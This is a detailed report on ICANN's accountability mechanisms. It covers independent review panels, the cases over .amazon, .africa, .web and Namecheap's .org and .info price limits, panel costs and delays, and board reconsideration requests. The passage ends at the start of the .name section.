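This standing rule is fairly generous, but it still favours claimants with a commercial stake. BTW Media, which covers the internet industry, points out that many ICANN decisions have small effects on very large numbers of people, none of whom can easily show an injury. People with a material interest but no standing can ask to submit arguments as an amicus, or friend of the court, but they can't start a case.

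### What can the panel decide?

The panel makes its own findings of fact and decides for itself whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws, so ICANN can't win merely by showing that it had some reason to believe it complied.

The main exception covers claims about how directors carried out their fiduciary duties (their legal duties of care and loyalty to the corporation). On these claims, the panel can't replace the board's judgment with its own if the board stayed "within the realm of reasonable business judgment." Under that wording, the exception does little to protect ICANN if the board never exercised any judgment. The Namecheap panel found that the board had left the price decision to the staff when it should have made the decision itself.

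The .amazon case, decided under older bylaws, illustrates the difference between reviewing a decision and making it. ICANN's board had rejected Amazon's applications after its advisory committee of governments opposed them. In 2017 a majority of the panel found that the board had treated this advice as conclusive when it should have made an independent judgment. The panel required the board to reconsider the applications but did not award Amazon the domain, so the board could in principle have refused again.

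Claimants can now challenge the conduct of individual directors, officers and staff as well as board decisions, so the current bylaws already meet Sophia Bekele's demand for a forum that can review more than the board's decisions. Claimants can also challenge ICANN's responses to requests for documents and its reliance on outside expert panels.

Some subjects are off limits:

- decisions about who runs country-code domains;
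- internet addresses and other numbering resources;
- the technical values that internet protocols use;
- decisions on applications to ICANN's grant programme, a recent addition;
- challenges by the Empowered Community to the results of formal policymaking, unless the constituency that approved the policy supports the challenge.

Nobody can also use an independent review to argue that ICANN exceeded its mission through the terms of registry and registrar contracts that were already in force on 1 October 2016. The same applies to renewals of those contracts.

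Most of the excluded subjects have their own institutions, such as the regional address bodies, and governments and local communities have a say in country-code domains. But someone whom ICANN harms in one of these areas can't use its strongest accountability mechanism, however clear the breach.

### From advice to a binding ruling

Work on independent review started in March 1999, when ICANN's first board appointed a ten-member committee to draft principles for it, according to ICANNWiki. For years, review panels mainly made recommendations. In the .africa case, for instance, the panel found in 2015 that ICANN had violated its bylaws and recommended that ICANN stop preparing to give the domain to a rival applicant and resume evaluating DotConnectAfrica's application.

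The 2016 reforms made the rulings binding. The new rules apply to cases that began on or after 1 October 2016 (ICANN, 2021), so they cover the Namecheap case but not .africa or .amazon. Under these rules, rulings bind ICANN "to the extent allowed by law", and a claimant accepts the same terms by filing.

Although the panel's rulings are binding, the bylaws allow the board to reject them. The board must consider each ruling at its next meeting where feasible and publicly announce whether it will comply and why. A rejected ruling still stands, and if the claimant goes to court, the judge is supposed to enforce it without rehearing the evidence or revisiting the panel's legal conclusions. If the Empowered Community wins a case, the board must comply within 30 days.

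ICANN has also waived, for independent reviews, certain defences that California law gives corporations accused of exceeding their powers. Without this waiver, a claimant might have had to argue over whether an outsider could enforce ICANN's mission.

The binding part of a ruling is mainly the finding that ICANN broke its rules. Namecheap won such a ruling, but not the order it most wanted, which was for ICANN to restore the price limits. According to ICANN's account, relayed in Samuels's mailing-list post *IRP Decision per Namecheap Challenge*, the panel distinguished between its power to "declare" a breach and its power to "recommend" what ICANN should do about it, and concluded that it could not order ICANN to restore the limits.

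### How long cases take and what they cost

Under the bylaws, panels should rule within six months of filing, but missing this target doesn't give a claimant grounds for a new case. The table compares five cases, using dates and costs from ICANNWiki, BTW Media and the Namecheap ruling. Costs are the panelists' total fees and expenses where known. For .amazon and .web, the table gives only the part the claimant had paid and ICANN had to refund.

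| Case | Filed | Ruling | Months | Panel costs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .africa | October 2013 | July 2015 | 21 | $403,467 | DotConnectAfrica |
| .eco and .hotel | March 2015 | February 2016 | 11 | $113,352 | ICANN |
| .amazon | March 2016 | July 2017 | 16 | At least $163,046 | Amazon |
| .web (first case) | November 2018 | May 2021 | 30 | At least $479,458 | Afilias, in part |
| Namecheap (first case) | February 2020 | December 2022 | 34 | $841,895 | Namecheap |

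None of the 15 rulings that ICANNWiki records came within six months. The fastest, the joint ruling on .eco and .hotel, took 11 months. The two cases in the table that began after the 2016 reforms took longer than the three older ones. Two cases are too few to show that the reforms slowed the process, and both involved a great deal of evidence, but the reforms clearly did not make it fast. Late panel appointments explain only part of the delay, since Namecheap waited another 29 months for a ruling after its panel was complete.

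The .web dispute has lasted longest. Afilias, which ran several top-level domains, was runner-up to Nu Dotco in a 2016 auction for .web. Nu Dotco bid $135 million with money from Verisign, the operator of .com, and kept Verisign's role secret. After the first ruling, Afilias's successor in the dispute, Altanovo, started a second case in July 2023. A full panel was in place by March 2024 and held its hearing in November 2025, but the case was still open in June 2026.

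Verisign took over .web the following month. Verisign (2026) announced that all the disputes were resolved and that the details were confidential. *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, an article on the domain industry news site Domain Incite, infers that Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw. If so, three years of independent review ended with a private payment and no public ruling on ICANN's conduct.

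ICANN now pays for the panels, which have become expensive. Each side pays its own lawyers unless the panel finds the losing side's position frivolous or abusive. In the Namecheap case, ICANN had to cover the panelists' fees in full and refund $58,750 that Namecheap had already paid. Losing claimants paid more under the older rules. The drug company Merck had to pay all the costs of its case in 2015, and the printing company Vistaprint had to pay 60%. The case brought by Commercial Connect, which wanted .shop, ended without a ruling in 2017 because the company failed to pay its share.

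A claimant's own legal bill is probably the larger obstacle, though nobody regularly publishes figures. In the first .web case, for example, ICANN had to pay Afilias $450,000 towards Afilias's legal fees for the request for emergency relief alone. A small organisation could not easily risk that much on a preliminary step.

Even established groups within ICANN find such challenges hard to afford. In May 2024 Susan Payne, who represents intellectual property interests on one of ICANN's policy councils, said her group had looked for partners to join it in filing a reconsideration request, but none had the money, Domain Incite reported. At the same meeting, Jeff Neuman, who had been an expert witness for Namecheap in an independent review, warned that the process would mean "years of litigation, outside counsel, and no progress".

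The Empowered Community could avoid this problem, because ICANN must pay all the costs of a community case, including lawyers and experts, but as of May 2024 the Community had never brought one. For other claimants who can't afford the process, the bylaws say only that ICANN "shall seek to establish means" for them to take part. Like the developers' promises to consider a pause, this commitment would be hard to enforce, because ICANN could meet it by trying, even if it failed.

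### Why the standing panel took so long

The bylaws call for a standing panel of at least seven members with legal expertise and knowledge of the domain name system. Members serve five-year terms, and ICANN can remove them only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. A standing panel should save time on appointing and training members. It might also make rulings more consistent, and its members would be less likely to overlook a precedent, as nearly happened in the Namecheap case.

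ICANN had failed to set up a review panel before. In 2001 it asked a nominating committee to find panel members, but the committee missed even an extended deadline. According to ICANNWiki, three committee members eventually submitted nine names, and the others did not take part.

To make appointments under the current bylaws, ICANN must first seek an organisation to provide administrative support and then call for candidates. Its constituencies nominate a slate, and the board confirms it. This gives the community a say in who judges ICANN, but many people have to act before anyone is appointed.

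In February 2022, more than five years after the reforms took effect, ICANN (2022) announced the seven community representatives who would propose the slate of panelists. Ninety-nine people applied, and the board approved 12 of them in January 2024, according to ICANN (2024). ICANN then had to sign contracts with the panelists and prepare them for cases. The names came out on 23 September 2024.

The number of stages can't explain why the nominating group started so late. Murphy (2024) notes in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges* that ICANN had first said it would create a standing panel more than a decade earlier. In an earlier article for the same site, he attributed the delay to years of lethargy at ICANN, which seems plausible. ICANN also had little reason to hurry, because the bylaws let the parties to a case choose outside panelists until the standing panel was ready.

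Appeals could not go ahead without a standing panel, since only the full panel can hear them. GCCIX, a company that wanted to run the .gcc domain, included the lack of a panel among its complaints when it began an independent review in 2021.

Most members of the first panel are lawyers or law professors with long experience of arbitration. One member is African and the others are North American or European, although the bylaws call for reasonable efforts to achieve geographic diversity. The drafting of the procedural rules has also raised questions about independence. In January 2024, Domain Incite reported that Jones Day, the law firm that defends ICANN in independent reviews, was to write the legal text of the revised rules.

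### How many cases, and who won?

ICANNWiki lists 22 independent reviews that began between 2008 and 2021. Adding the second Namecheap case and the second .web case brings the total to 24:

- **The claimant won 10.** These were the cases over .xxx, .africa, .persiangulf, .sport, .charity and .amazon, one over .inc, .llc and .llp, one over .islam and .halal, the first Namecheap case and, in part, the first .web case.
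- **ICANN won 5.** The claimants were Booking.com, Vistaprint, Merck, the domain company Donuts, and the group of applicants for .eco and .hotel.
- **Seven ended without a ruling.** One over .xxx was settled, and the second .web case apparently was too. The claimants withdrew a case over .radio and the second Namecheap case. Commercial Connect's two cases over .shop and one over .thai also closed early.
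- **Two have no recorded result.** The second .hotel case appears to be over, judging by a report from Domain Incite. The .gcc case was still open in 2022, after ICANN's board had authorised an attempt to pause it for talks with governments.

ICANN has therefore lost two-thirds of the cases that reached a ruling, which is good evidence that the panels are willing to rule against the organisation that pays them. Some results were mixed, however. In the first .web case, the panel found that ICANN had broken its rules but sided with ICANN on most of the remedies Afilias sought. Booking.com lost, but its panel split the costs evenly and suggested that ICANN address the problem Booking.com had raised before accepting more applications.

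The figures don't measure how often ICANN breaks its bylaws. Claimants who expect to spend years and large sums on a case will usually file only if they think it is strong, which should raise their success rate. Other disputes may end in the confidential talks before filing. BTW Media found no public record of how many people decided against filing because of the cost.

Nearly all the known cases are about who should run a particular top-level domain, or whether anyone should. The right to run one can be worth millions of dollars, enough to justify a long legal fight. In the dispute over prices, a charity with a single .org address faced the same risk of higher fees as Namecheap, and might well have had standing under the panel's reasoning. But the increase would probably have cost the charity a few dollars a year, too little to justify hiring arbitration lawyers.

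## What changes after ICANN loses a case?

ICANN has lost ten independent reviews, and the winning claimants in five of them got very different results. The companies that applied for .xxx and .amazon eventually got their domains. DotConnectAfrica got a new evaluation of its bid for .africa and failed it. Afilias proved that ICANN had treated it unfairly over .web, but a rival now runs that domain. Namecheap proved that ICANN had committed three breaches in its handling of .org and .info prices, but ICANN never restored the price limits.

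ICANN did not openly defy the panel in any of these cases. Each time, the panel ruled on whether ICANN had broken its own rules and left the next decision to ICANN's board, so the outcome for the claimant depended largely on the board.

### Findings, recommendations and orders

A finding establishes that ICANN broke its articles or bylaws. A recommendation is a proposed response to the breach, which ICANN may decline. An order is binding on ICANN, and a court can enforce it.

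Namecheap asked its panel to declare that ICANN "must" annul the decision on prices, and ICANN objected that this would amount to an order. In its International Centre for Dispute Resolution ruling, the panel agreed with ICANN, somewhat reluctantly. It accepted that a body that can find a violation can normally also order a remedy. But the bylaws had distinguished between declaring and recommending since 2002, and the 2016 reforms did not add a power to order specific action.

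The panel also had difficulty reconciling ICANN's consent to be bound by rulings with its board's right to reject them. It applied the common interpretive rule that a specific clause overrides a general one, and concluded that the board's right to reject prevails. Earlier panels had been just as cautious. The Vistaprint panel held in 2015 that it could not require the board to act or refrain from acting, and the first .web panel, working under the reformed bylaws, also limited itself to recommendations.

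Costs are the main exception, because a panel can order ICANN to pay a specific sum.

Even the power to recommend is narrow under the bylaws, which mention only recommendations that ICANN freeze a decision or take interim steps until the board has considered the ruling. The Namecheap panel nevertheless made seven recommendations, several of them about lasting changes, because it thought that guidance would help ICANN comply in future and prevent more disputes. ICANN conceded that the panel could recommend specific action, and had little reason to object because it was free to decline the recommendations.

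### .xxx: an advisory ruling that ICANN followed

In 2004 ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a domain for adult websites, as a sponsored domain, which serves a particular community and has an organisation to represent it. ICANN's board accepted in 2005 that the application met the criteria for sponsorship, but rejected the application in 2007 after objections from governments and others. In February 2010 a majority of the review panel found that the board had broken its commitment to apply documented policies neutrally and fairly when it reversed its earlier conclusion.

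The same panel held that its ruling was only advisory, so ICANN could have turned ICM down again without breaking any compliance rule. Instead, the board approved .xxx in March 2011, although governments still objected. ICANN and ICM signed the contract on 31 March, according to ICANN's *Minutes* (2024) of a November 2024 board meeting in Istanbul, where the board also approved a renewal. The new contract drops the sponsorship arrangement but keeps many of ICM's commitments to run the domain responsibly, which puts .xxx on much the same terms as .adult, .porn and .sex.

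ICM therefore got everything it wanted from the weakest kind of ruling. ICANN probably had special reasons to cooperate. The ruling was the first from any independent review, and if ICANN had ignored it, few people would have taken the procedure seriously again. The US government also still had a contract with ICANN, which gave the board a reason to look accountable.

### .africa: a second chance that failed

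A week after the .africa ruling of July 2015, ICANN's board agreed to resume evaluating DotConnectAfrica's application and to hold back the rival's.

DotConnectAfrica still had to pass the evaluation. Because .africa names a continent, an applicant needed documented support from at least 60% of Africa's governments. ICANN's evaluators concluded that DotConnectAfrica did not have that support. The African Union's commission backed the rival, ZA Central Registry, which took over the domain in February 2017.

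Sophia Bekele, DotConnectAfrica's founder, counts this among the victories that changed little. But the panel had found only that ICANN broke its rules in handling the application, not that her organisation deserved the domain. The ruling delayed the rival by about a year and a half and gave DotConnectAfrica a second evaluation. An applicant that wins a fair hearing can still lose the domain if it lacks a required qualification. Whether the second evaluation was fair is a separate question, which DotConnectAfrica took to court rather than to another review panel.

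DotConnectAfrica sued ICANN in California in January 2016. The list of filings on its *DCA Trust v. ICANN Court Case* page shows that the two sides were still arguing in late 2017 over the sworn questioning of an ICANN director, among other things. An argument that DotConnectAfrica had made years earlier, during the independent review, decided the case. Applicants for new domains have to promise not to sue ICANN. DotConnectAfrica had told the review panel that this promise made the review its only forum, so the panel's ruling had to bind ICANN, and the panel agreed.

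A trial judge held in 2019 that DotConnectAfrica could not win on that basis and then sue anyway, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2021. The rule, called judicial estoppel, stops a party that has succeeded with one position from taking the opposite position in a later case.

The promise not to sue is one of the best arguments for treating a review as binding, but a claimant who relies on that promise may lose the chance to go to court if ICANN's response is disappointing. A second independent review is safer, and Afilias's successor and Namecheap both later tried one.

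### .amazon: the board decides again

The 2017 .amazon ruling also sent the matter back to the board, which had to judge for itself whether there were good public-policy reasons to refuse the domain.

The board spent most of the next two years encouraging Amazon and the eight countries of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization to reach a deal, but they failed to agree. In May 2019 the board accepted Amazon's own proposal, which included setting aside names with cultural significance for the region, and let the application proceed. The domain went live in 2020.

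This case is probably the best evidence that a ruling can change a result. ICANN rejected Amazon's application before the review and approved it afterwards, although it was not ordered to and several governments objected. Amazon also improved its offer, so the ruling was not the only cause, but there would have been no further negotiation without the ruling.

In its later defence against Namecheap, ICANN argued that a panel's findings were enough and that panels did not need the power to issue orders, because its board had acted on the .amazon and .africa rulings. The argument has some merit, but in both cases the panel had asked for a new evaluation or a new decision, which the board could provide without committing to a particular result.

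### .web: a win that looked like a loss

Three accounts of the first .web ruling describe the outcome differently. Afilias (2021) announced that it had prevailed and that the panel had unanimously found ICANN's treatment of its complaints neither fair nor transparent. ICANN (2021) led with the panel's conclusion that the board, not the panel, should decide who would run .web, then acknowledged that the panel had found breaches of two bylaw provisions. The industry news site Domain Name Wire, looking back in July 2026, wrote that Afilias had lost.

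Afilias won a finding against ICANN but did not get the domain. It had argued that Nu Dotco's secret deal with Verisign broke the application rules, and it wanted the panel to disqualify Nu Dotco. ICANN had never decided whether the deal was allowed. The panel thought ICANN should decide this first, and accepted ICANN's argument that it would be improper for arbitrators to dictate the consequences of any violation by Nu Dotco.

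ICANN was in a somewhat awkward position as judge because it had run the .web auction and so received Nu Dotco's payment, an amount set by Afilias's losing bid. In a private auction, the losing applicants would have shared the proceeds. According to Domain Name Wire, one competitor had promised Nu Dotco at least $17 million if Nu Dotco lost such an auction. Another applicant, Donuts, had sued ICANN over .web, but a judge dismissed the case because applicants had given up their right to sue.

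In April 2023 ICANN's board decided that Nu Dotco had not broken the rules, so Altanovo began the second review. The new panel would have had to judge whether the board had answered the question properly this time, but Verisign took control of .web in July 2026 before any ruling appeared.

Domain Name Wire and Domain Incite both infer from Verisign's wording that it paid Altanovo to settle, though neither cites direct evidence. Verisign had good reason to settle because it plans to start selling .web names later in 2026, and Domain Incite suspects that it wanted to do so before new domains from the 2026 application round reach the market.

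If Altanovo was paid, the 2021 finding helped Altanovo by giving it a credible second case, and therefore the power to delay a valuable product. But this is an odd sort of accountability, because the payment would have come from Verisign when it was ICANN that had broken its rules.

### Price limits on .org and .info

The panel in Namecheap's case found that ICANN had not acted openly and transparently, that its staff had made a policy decision that belonged to the board, and that it had not followed the procedures meant to ensure that it serves the global public interest. These three breaches concern how ICANN decided to remove the price limits. The panel did not rule that ICANN should have kept them.

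The International Centre for Dispute Resolution ruling particularly criticizes ICANN for failing to explain its decision. ICANN had not told the public why the limits were no longer needed, nor had it considered whether .org had special power over its own part of the market, where many customers are charities. It also claimed legal privilege for almost all its internal documents, which left virtually no record of how it had reached its decision.

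The panel recommended that the board itself decide how to respond, and that it consider an open process, with a wide range of participants, to examine whether price limits served the public interest. It suggested hiring an economist. If the board concluded that limits were desirable, the panel said, ICANN should try to add them to the contracts. ICANN could also approach the operators without waiting for a study. The panel also recommended that the board consider clearer guidelines on which decisions it had to make itself.

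On 21 January 2023, less than a month after the ruling, the board acknowledged the breaches and approved the refund that the panel had ordered. The board took much longer to respond to the panel's recommendations. A board committee examined them first, and in June the board decided to hire an economist, Gregory Leonard of Charles River Associates.

Leonard reported in February 2024 that neither .org nor .info had "substantial and durable market power", meaning the ability to keep prices well above a competitive level for a long time. In the four years since the price limits ended, .org's price had not risen and .info's had stayed within what the limits would have allowed. Both domains were losing registrations while others grew. He added that .org's operator is a nonprofit, and that customers of either domain who feared an increase could renew for up to ten years at the current price.

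Namecheap objected that Leonard had not estimated how customers would respond to higher prices, which is the usual way to find out whether they have good alternatives. Leonard replied that the data for this were not available and that his methods were standard. Namecheap also suspected that the operators were waiting for the dispute to end before raising prices. This is difficult to test, but it weakens the evidence from those four years, because a company that expects a ruling on its prices has a reason not to raise them, even if it has no competitors.

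On 10 November 2024, thirteen directors voted to leave the contracts without price limits, and two abstained over possible conflicts of interest. ICANN said in the minutes that it "is not a price regulator", lacks the expertise to become one, and could do harm by setting a limit at the wrong level.

The board said it had considered all seven recommendations. It had carried out some of them by making the decision itself, hiring an economist and publishing its reasons. It did little to address others. The panel had wanted a process open to diverse participants, but the board relied on the comments from 2019 and a letter from Namecheap. It classified its decision as administrative, which meant it needed no public comment. It did not report approaching the operators. It told the chief executive to consider whether clearer guidelines would be useful, but BTW Media had found no published result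 by the end of July 2026.

Namecheap's victory entitled it to a better process, but that process led to the same result. The board did, however, make a formal decision and publish its reasons, which it had not done in 2019. BTW Media points out that if the board had done this before ICANN signed the contracts, the panel would have had a much weaker case against ICANN, even with identical contracts.

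### What happened to the prices

The wholesale price of .org had not risen by February 2026, nearly seven years after the limit ended. The .info operator, a for-profit company now called Identity Digital, raised its price every year from 2020 to 2025, taking it from $10.84 to $19, according to Domain Incite.

That is an increase of about 75%, roughly three times the rise in US consumer prices over the same period. This is hard to reconcile with Leonard's finding that .info's price had kept in line with inflation, unless he measured from a much earlier year.

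Even so, the old limit would not have prevented these increases. According to BTW Media, the 2013 contracts applied the 10% limit to the maximum price, not to the price the operator actually charged. The maximum for .info was $8.16 at the end of 2013 and could rise 10% a year, so it would have passed $25 by 2025. An operator that charged less than the maximum could raise its price to that level later, so Identity Digital could have charged $19 with the limit in place.

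Customers lost protection against a larger price increase in future. The operators must give 180 days' notice before raising most renewal prices, so the February 2026 figures came too early to show whether Namecheap's withdrawal a few months before had made the operators more willing to raise them. The contracts run until 2029.

### What a court could add

In January 2024, while the board was still considering the recommendations, Namecheap had asked a Los Angeles court to confirm the panel's ruling and order ICANN to carry out the recommendations. Confirmation gives an arbitration award the status of a court judgment. ICANN asked the judge to dismiss the case, but the judge refused.

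On 18 February 2025 the court confirmed the ruling and awarded Namecheap $1,563.58 in court costs. It denied Namecheap's other requests but left it free to make them again.

In a motion that April, Namecheap (2025) asked for three orders requiring ICANN to approach the operators about price limits, consider changes to how it makes decisions, and seek new contract terms if a properly open process showed that limits were in the public interest. Namecheap argued that the bylaws restrict what a panel can order but don't restrict a court, and couldn't, because no corporation may put itself beyond the reach of the law. It complained that ICANN was in effect "judgment-proof" if neither a panel nor a court could make it act.

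The panel's own words gave the motion some support. The panel had written that the board could reject compliance but that this did not mean it should, especially since the claimant could then go to court. That warning would have no force if a court could only repeat the panel's findings.

The court refused on 31 July 2025. Its order adopted ICANN's statement that "there is nothing for this Court to enforce" (quoted in Murphy, 2025, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*). The judge reasoned that ICANN had considered the recommendations, as Namecheap's own evidence showed, and had not rejected any of the panel's findings.

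The court's reasoning follows the bylaws fairly closely. They allow a claimant to seek enforcement if the board rejects a panel's decision, but ICANN's board had accepted every finding and paid what it owed. A judge confirming an award also cannot normally add to it. Still, the result lets the board avoid unwelcome recommendations without openly rejecting a ruling, which could land it in court. It has apparently complied if it accepts the finding, studies the recommendations at length and then declines them.

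Namecheap had meanwhile begun its second independent review in September 2024. It asked the new panel to order ICANN to annul the price decision and implement the recommendations within 90 days. In response, ICANN (2024) maintained that the first panel's findings were binding but its recommendations were not. It also argued that Namecheap had no standing, because being dissatisfied with ICANN's answer to a recommendation is not a harm. ICANN accepted that the position would be different if it had refused to pay the refund.

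If a panel accepted this argument about standing, a claimant could not challenge ICANN's response to a recommendation, however poor, as long as ICANN had paid its bills. No panel has ruled on the argument in Namecheap's case. Namecheap's lawyers withdrew the claim without prejudice in November 2025, so the company may file again (Petillion and Janssen, 2025, *Namecheap, Inc. v. ICANN, ICDR Case No. 01-24-0007-7322*). Each side paid its own costs. No independent body has therefore decided whether the board's 2024 decision cured the breaches of 2019.

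### When did winning change the result?

Bekele's claim that claimants win without getting a meaningful remedy fits some of these cases much better than others. The table shows who besides the claimant stood to lose from the board's next decision.

| Case | Others with a stake | Did the claimant get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| .xxx | Governments that objected | Yes |
| .amazon | Governments that objected | Yes |
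| .africa | A rival applicant with wide government support | No |
| .web | A rival applicant that had paid $135 million | No, but it probably received money |
| .org and .info | Operators with signed ten-year contracts | No |

In the two successful cases, ICANN could give the claimant what it wanted by changing its mind. The governments were unhappy, but none was applying for the domain or had a contract that ICANN would have to break. In the other three, helping the claimant would have meant taking something away from another company. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the claimants' arguments also differed in strength, but the pattern makes sense because a board told to reconsider a decision will find it easiest to change when nobody yet relies on it.

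The pattern also suggests that the 2016 reforms did not make rulings more effective. ICM and Amazon both won under the older rules, and ICM's ruling was expressly advisory. Afilias and Namecheap were the first claimants to win under the binding rules, but the board did not give them the decisions they wanted. A binding finding is of little use to a claimant if the board would have accepted the finding anyway and the dispute is about what should happen next.

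Still, even Namecheap gained something by winning. It recovered its share of the panel's costs, forced ICANN's board to take responsibility for a decision that staff had made, and obtained a published explanation and an economic study that critics can now dispute. These are real gains for the public, but they were much less useful to Namecheap, which had paid its own lawyers for five years seeking lower and more predictable prices.

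### Should panels be able to order more?

ICANN's defenders have a good reason for keeping the remedies weak. The panel in the Namecheap case admitted that it knew ICANN's internal operations, and the many groups with an interest in its decisions, only from the case itself. Restoring the price limits would have set a policy for millions of domain names at the request of one company that buys them wholesale. The operators, who would have borne the cost, were not parties to the case and had no chance to defend their contracts.

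ICANN's policies are also supposed to come from its community. The public comments on prices were overwhelmingly one-sided, but the number of comments on each side doesn't decide policy. If the losing side could get its preferred policy from arbitrators, it would have less reason to persuade anyone else.

These objections are strong against letting a panel choose the policy, but much weaker against letting it control the procedure. Courts that review government agencies often set a decision aside and send it back without telling the agency what to decide. A panel with a similar power could have ordered ICANN's board to hold a public consultation on price limits and reach a decision within six months, without making any policy itself. The panel in Namecheap's case could only recommend such a process, and the board did not carry one out.

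Setting aside the original decision would have been harder, because ICANN had already signed the contracts. Its staff published their reports on the public comments on 3 June 2019, and ICANN signed 27 days later, which left far too little time for anyone to complete a challenge. By the time the panel ruled, the new terms had been in force for more than three years. An automatic pause before ICANN signs a disputed contract might have helped Namecheap more than a stronger final order.

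### What ICANN obeyed

When ordered to pay money, ICANN did so promptly and without argument. It approved the refund to Namecheap in less than a month. Such orders need no interpretation, and a court could easily have enforced them.

ICANN also complied when panels told it to reconsider something. The .africa evaluation resumed within days. The board took far longer to make new decisions: about 13 months for .xxx, and 22 or 23 months each for .amazon, .web and the price limits. No panel had set a deadline. An applicant for a domain can sometimes wait that long because the domain will still be there. But if a panel found that a company had released an AI model without the safeguards it had promised, a new decision 22 months later would probably come when hardly anyone still used the model.

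ICANN was least responsive to recommendations about what result to aim for or how to work in future. It could satisfy these by considering them, and it considered the ones about prices at ten meetings before the final vote. No panel in these five cases ordered ICANN to reach a particular decision, so the cases don't show whether it would have obeyed such an order.

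## Does asking the board to reconsider its own decisions work?

An independent review can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees, so most people who think ICANN has broken its rules need a cheaper option. They can file a reconsideration request, which asks ICANN's board to look again at something the board or staff did. People filed 17 of these requests between late 2020 and the end of 2025, and none of the 15 with recorded outcomes succeeded.

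### From the form to the vote

The requester must show material harm and normally has 30 days to file. For a board decision, the 30 days start when ICANN publishes the resolution, or its reasons if those come later. According to BTW Media, the 30 days for a staff decision start when the requester knew or should have known about it. The argument is limited to 25 double-spaced pages. A requester can complain that ICANN overlooked important information, but not if the requester could have supplied it at the time and didn't.

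A request for reconsideration can challenge only the conduct of ICANN's board and staff. In 2022 the drug company Zydus lost a dispute over zydus.com before a panel of the World Intellectual Property Organization and asked ICANN to overturn the ruling. ICANN dismissed the request because neither its board nor its staff had taken part in the ruling. Zydus then filed another request against the dismissal, as Murphy (2022) reported in *RDNH loser files second appeal*.

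The Board Accountability Mechanisms Committee, a group of three to seven directors, screens each request and can dismiss it without considering whether the complaint is justified. Otherwise, the committee makes a recommendation, and the requester has 15 days to respond in up to ten pages. The full board then votes and can depart from the recommendation. The deadlines for the committee and the board are flexible. A footnote in ICANN's *2024 Reconsideration Requests* (2024) quotes the bylaws, under which the committee must "endeavor" to finish within 90 days and the board has another 45, or longer if necessary.

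Only ICANN directors therefore have the power to decide. This is less of a problem when the complaint is about staff, because the directors did not make the original decision, although they rely on the same lawyers. When the complaint is about a board resolution, the board is reviewing its own decision.

The dispute over .org prices allows a rare comparison between the board and an outside judge. Namecheap asked for reconsideration in 2019, before it began its independent review. Three of the committee's four members withdrew over possible conflicts of interest, so the request went to ICANN's outside lawyers and then to the full board. Murphy reported that a staff lawyer told the directors there was no evidence that ICANN had ignored the public consultation. The board denied the request unanimously. Three years later, the independent panel found three breaches in the decision on .org prices.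 The panel was more independent than the board, but it had also heard more evidence. Still, one of the breaches was that staff had made a decision that belonged to the board, which the directors could have known without a hearing.

### The ombudsman

The ombudsman is supposed to give the committee an outside opinion, but for several years rarely did. A group of .hotel applicants found that the ombudsman had withdrawn from all 14 requests about new top-level domains since 2017.

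The bylaws require the ombudsman to withdraw if he has already taken a position on the matter. Herb Waye, then the ombudsman, told Murphy in 2021 that he applied this rule to anything his office had decided in about 18 years, including confidential complaints by other people about similar issues. Anyone who took a problem to the ombudsman first could therefore lose his help with a later reconsideration request. Murphy suggested that a company might file a complaint just to keep the ombudsman out of a rival's case. Waye thought this was possible in theory, though he expected to notice.

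The ombudsman has evaluated at least four requests since then and did not support the requester in any of them. He called Zydus's second request a "misuse" of the process (Murphy, 2022, *You can't appeal a UDRP appeal, ICANN Ombudsman says*). The request was weak and the criticism fair, and four cases are too few to show bias. But the ombudsman's independence has limits, because the board approves his annual bonus. In 2019 it did so at the same meeting where it turned Namecheap down.

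There is also no formal way to challenge the ombudsman's work. When someone tried in 2025, the committee dismissed the request because the ombudsman is neither board nor staff. The committee acknowledged the gap and said it would keep considering how people might give feedback, according to ICANN's *Board Accountability Mechanisms Committee (BAMC) Activities Report*.

### What happened to 17 requests

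The table groups the requests by the year in ICANN's reference number, starting with the last request of 2020. The outcomes come from ICANN's annual reports, status tables and minutes, and from BTW Media for some 2022 and 2023 requests.

| Year | Filed | Dismissed at the outset | Denied after review | Withdrawn | Granted | No result on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (last request) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
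| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two of the requests have no recorded result. Both date from October 2024 or later, and both looked hopeless. In one, a man asked ICANN to take .com away from Verisign and give it to his own company. The other came from a woman who had lost a cybersquatting case to Meta.

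The withdrawals are harder to interpret. In December 2021, Dot Hip Hop filed a request complaining that ICANN's staff had failed to approve the transfer of .hiphop to it. The request passed the committee's screening on 11 January 2022, and the company withdrew it two days later. ICANN's *2022 Annual Report on Accountability Mechanisms* (2022) doesn't give a reason. The company may have got what it wanted, in which case the request worked without being granted.

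Of the ten dismissed requests, four were not about the conduct of ICANN's board or staff, such as a request for help getting domains back from the registrar GoDaddy. A fifth, about a liability waiver for people attending an ICANN meeting, did not identify any policy that ICANN had broken or any information it had overlooked. The committee dismissed the other five mainly because the requesters had not shown that they were harmed.

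### A denial in March 2026

Nick Pelts believed he owned hitechbuy.com. The registration expired, and he complained to ICANN that the registrar (the company that registers names for customers) had not sent the required reminders. ICANN's compliance staff closed the complaint on 9 October 2025, and Pelts asked the board to reconsider.

The committee accepted the request for review on 5 December. The ombudsman found no grounds for it, and the committee recommended denial on 5 February 2026. Pelts replied on 20 February. On 8 March, five months after the staff closed the complaint, the board voted unanimously to deny the request.

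The board's reasons, which ICANN published in full, are persuasive. A registrar only has to send reminders to the registered holder of a name. Every document Pelts supplied listed a reseller as the holder, so the registrar had no duty to warn him. Pelts also argued that he could use the complaint process to obtain records for a lawsuit, and the board called this improper.

Pelts may still have a real grievance, since he would have struggled to renew a name if nobody told him it was expiring. But his complaint was about the reseller, or about a rule that leaves a reseller's customers unprotected, and reconsideration can't change a rule. At the same meeting, the board denied another request from a man who thought a registrar had suspended a domain in the wrong way. ICANN's rules let the registrar choose the method.

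### The .name reversal

In 2026, after nine requests for reconsideration, the requesters got the result they wanted, though the board had not granted any of the requests. When .name opened 25 years ago, customers could register names in the form john.smith.name, with matching email addresses. In April, Verisign, which runs the domain, asked ICANN for permission to end both services, including for existing customers. About 22,000 names would have disappeared.

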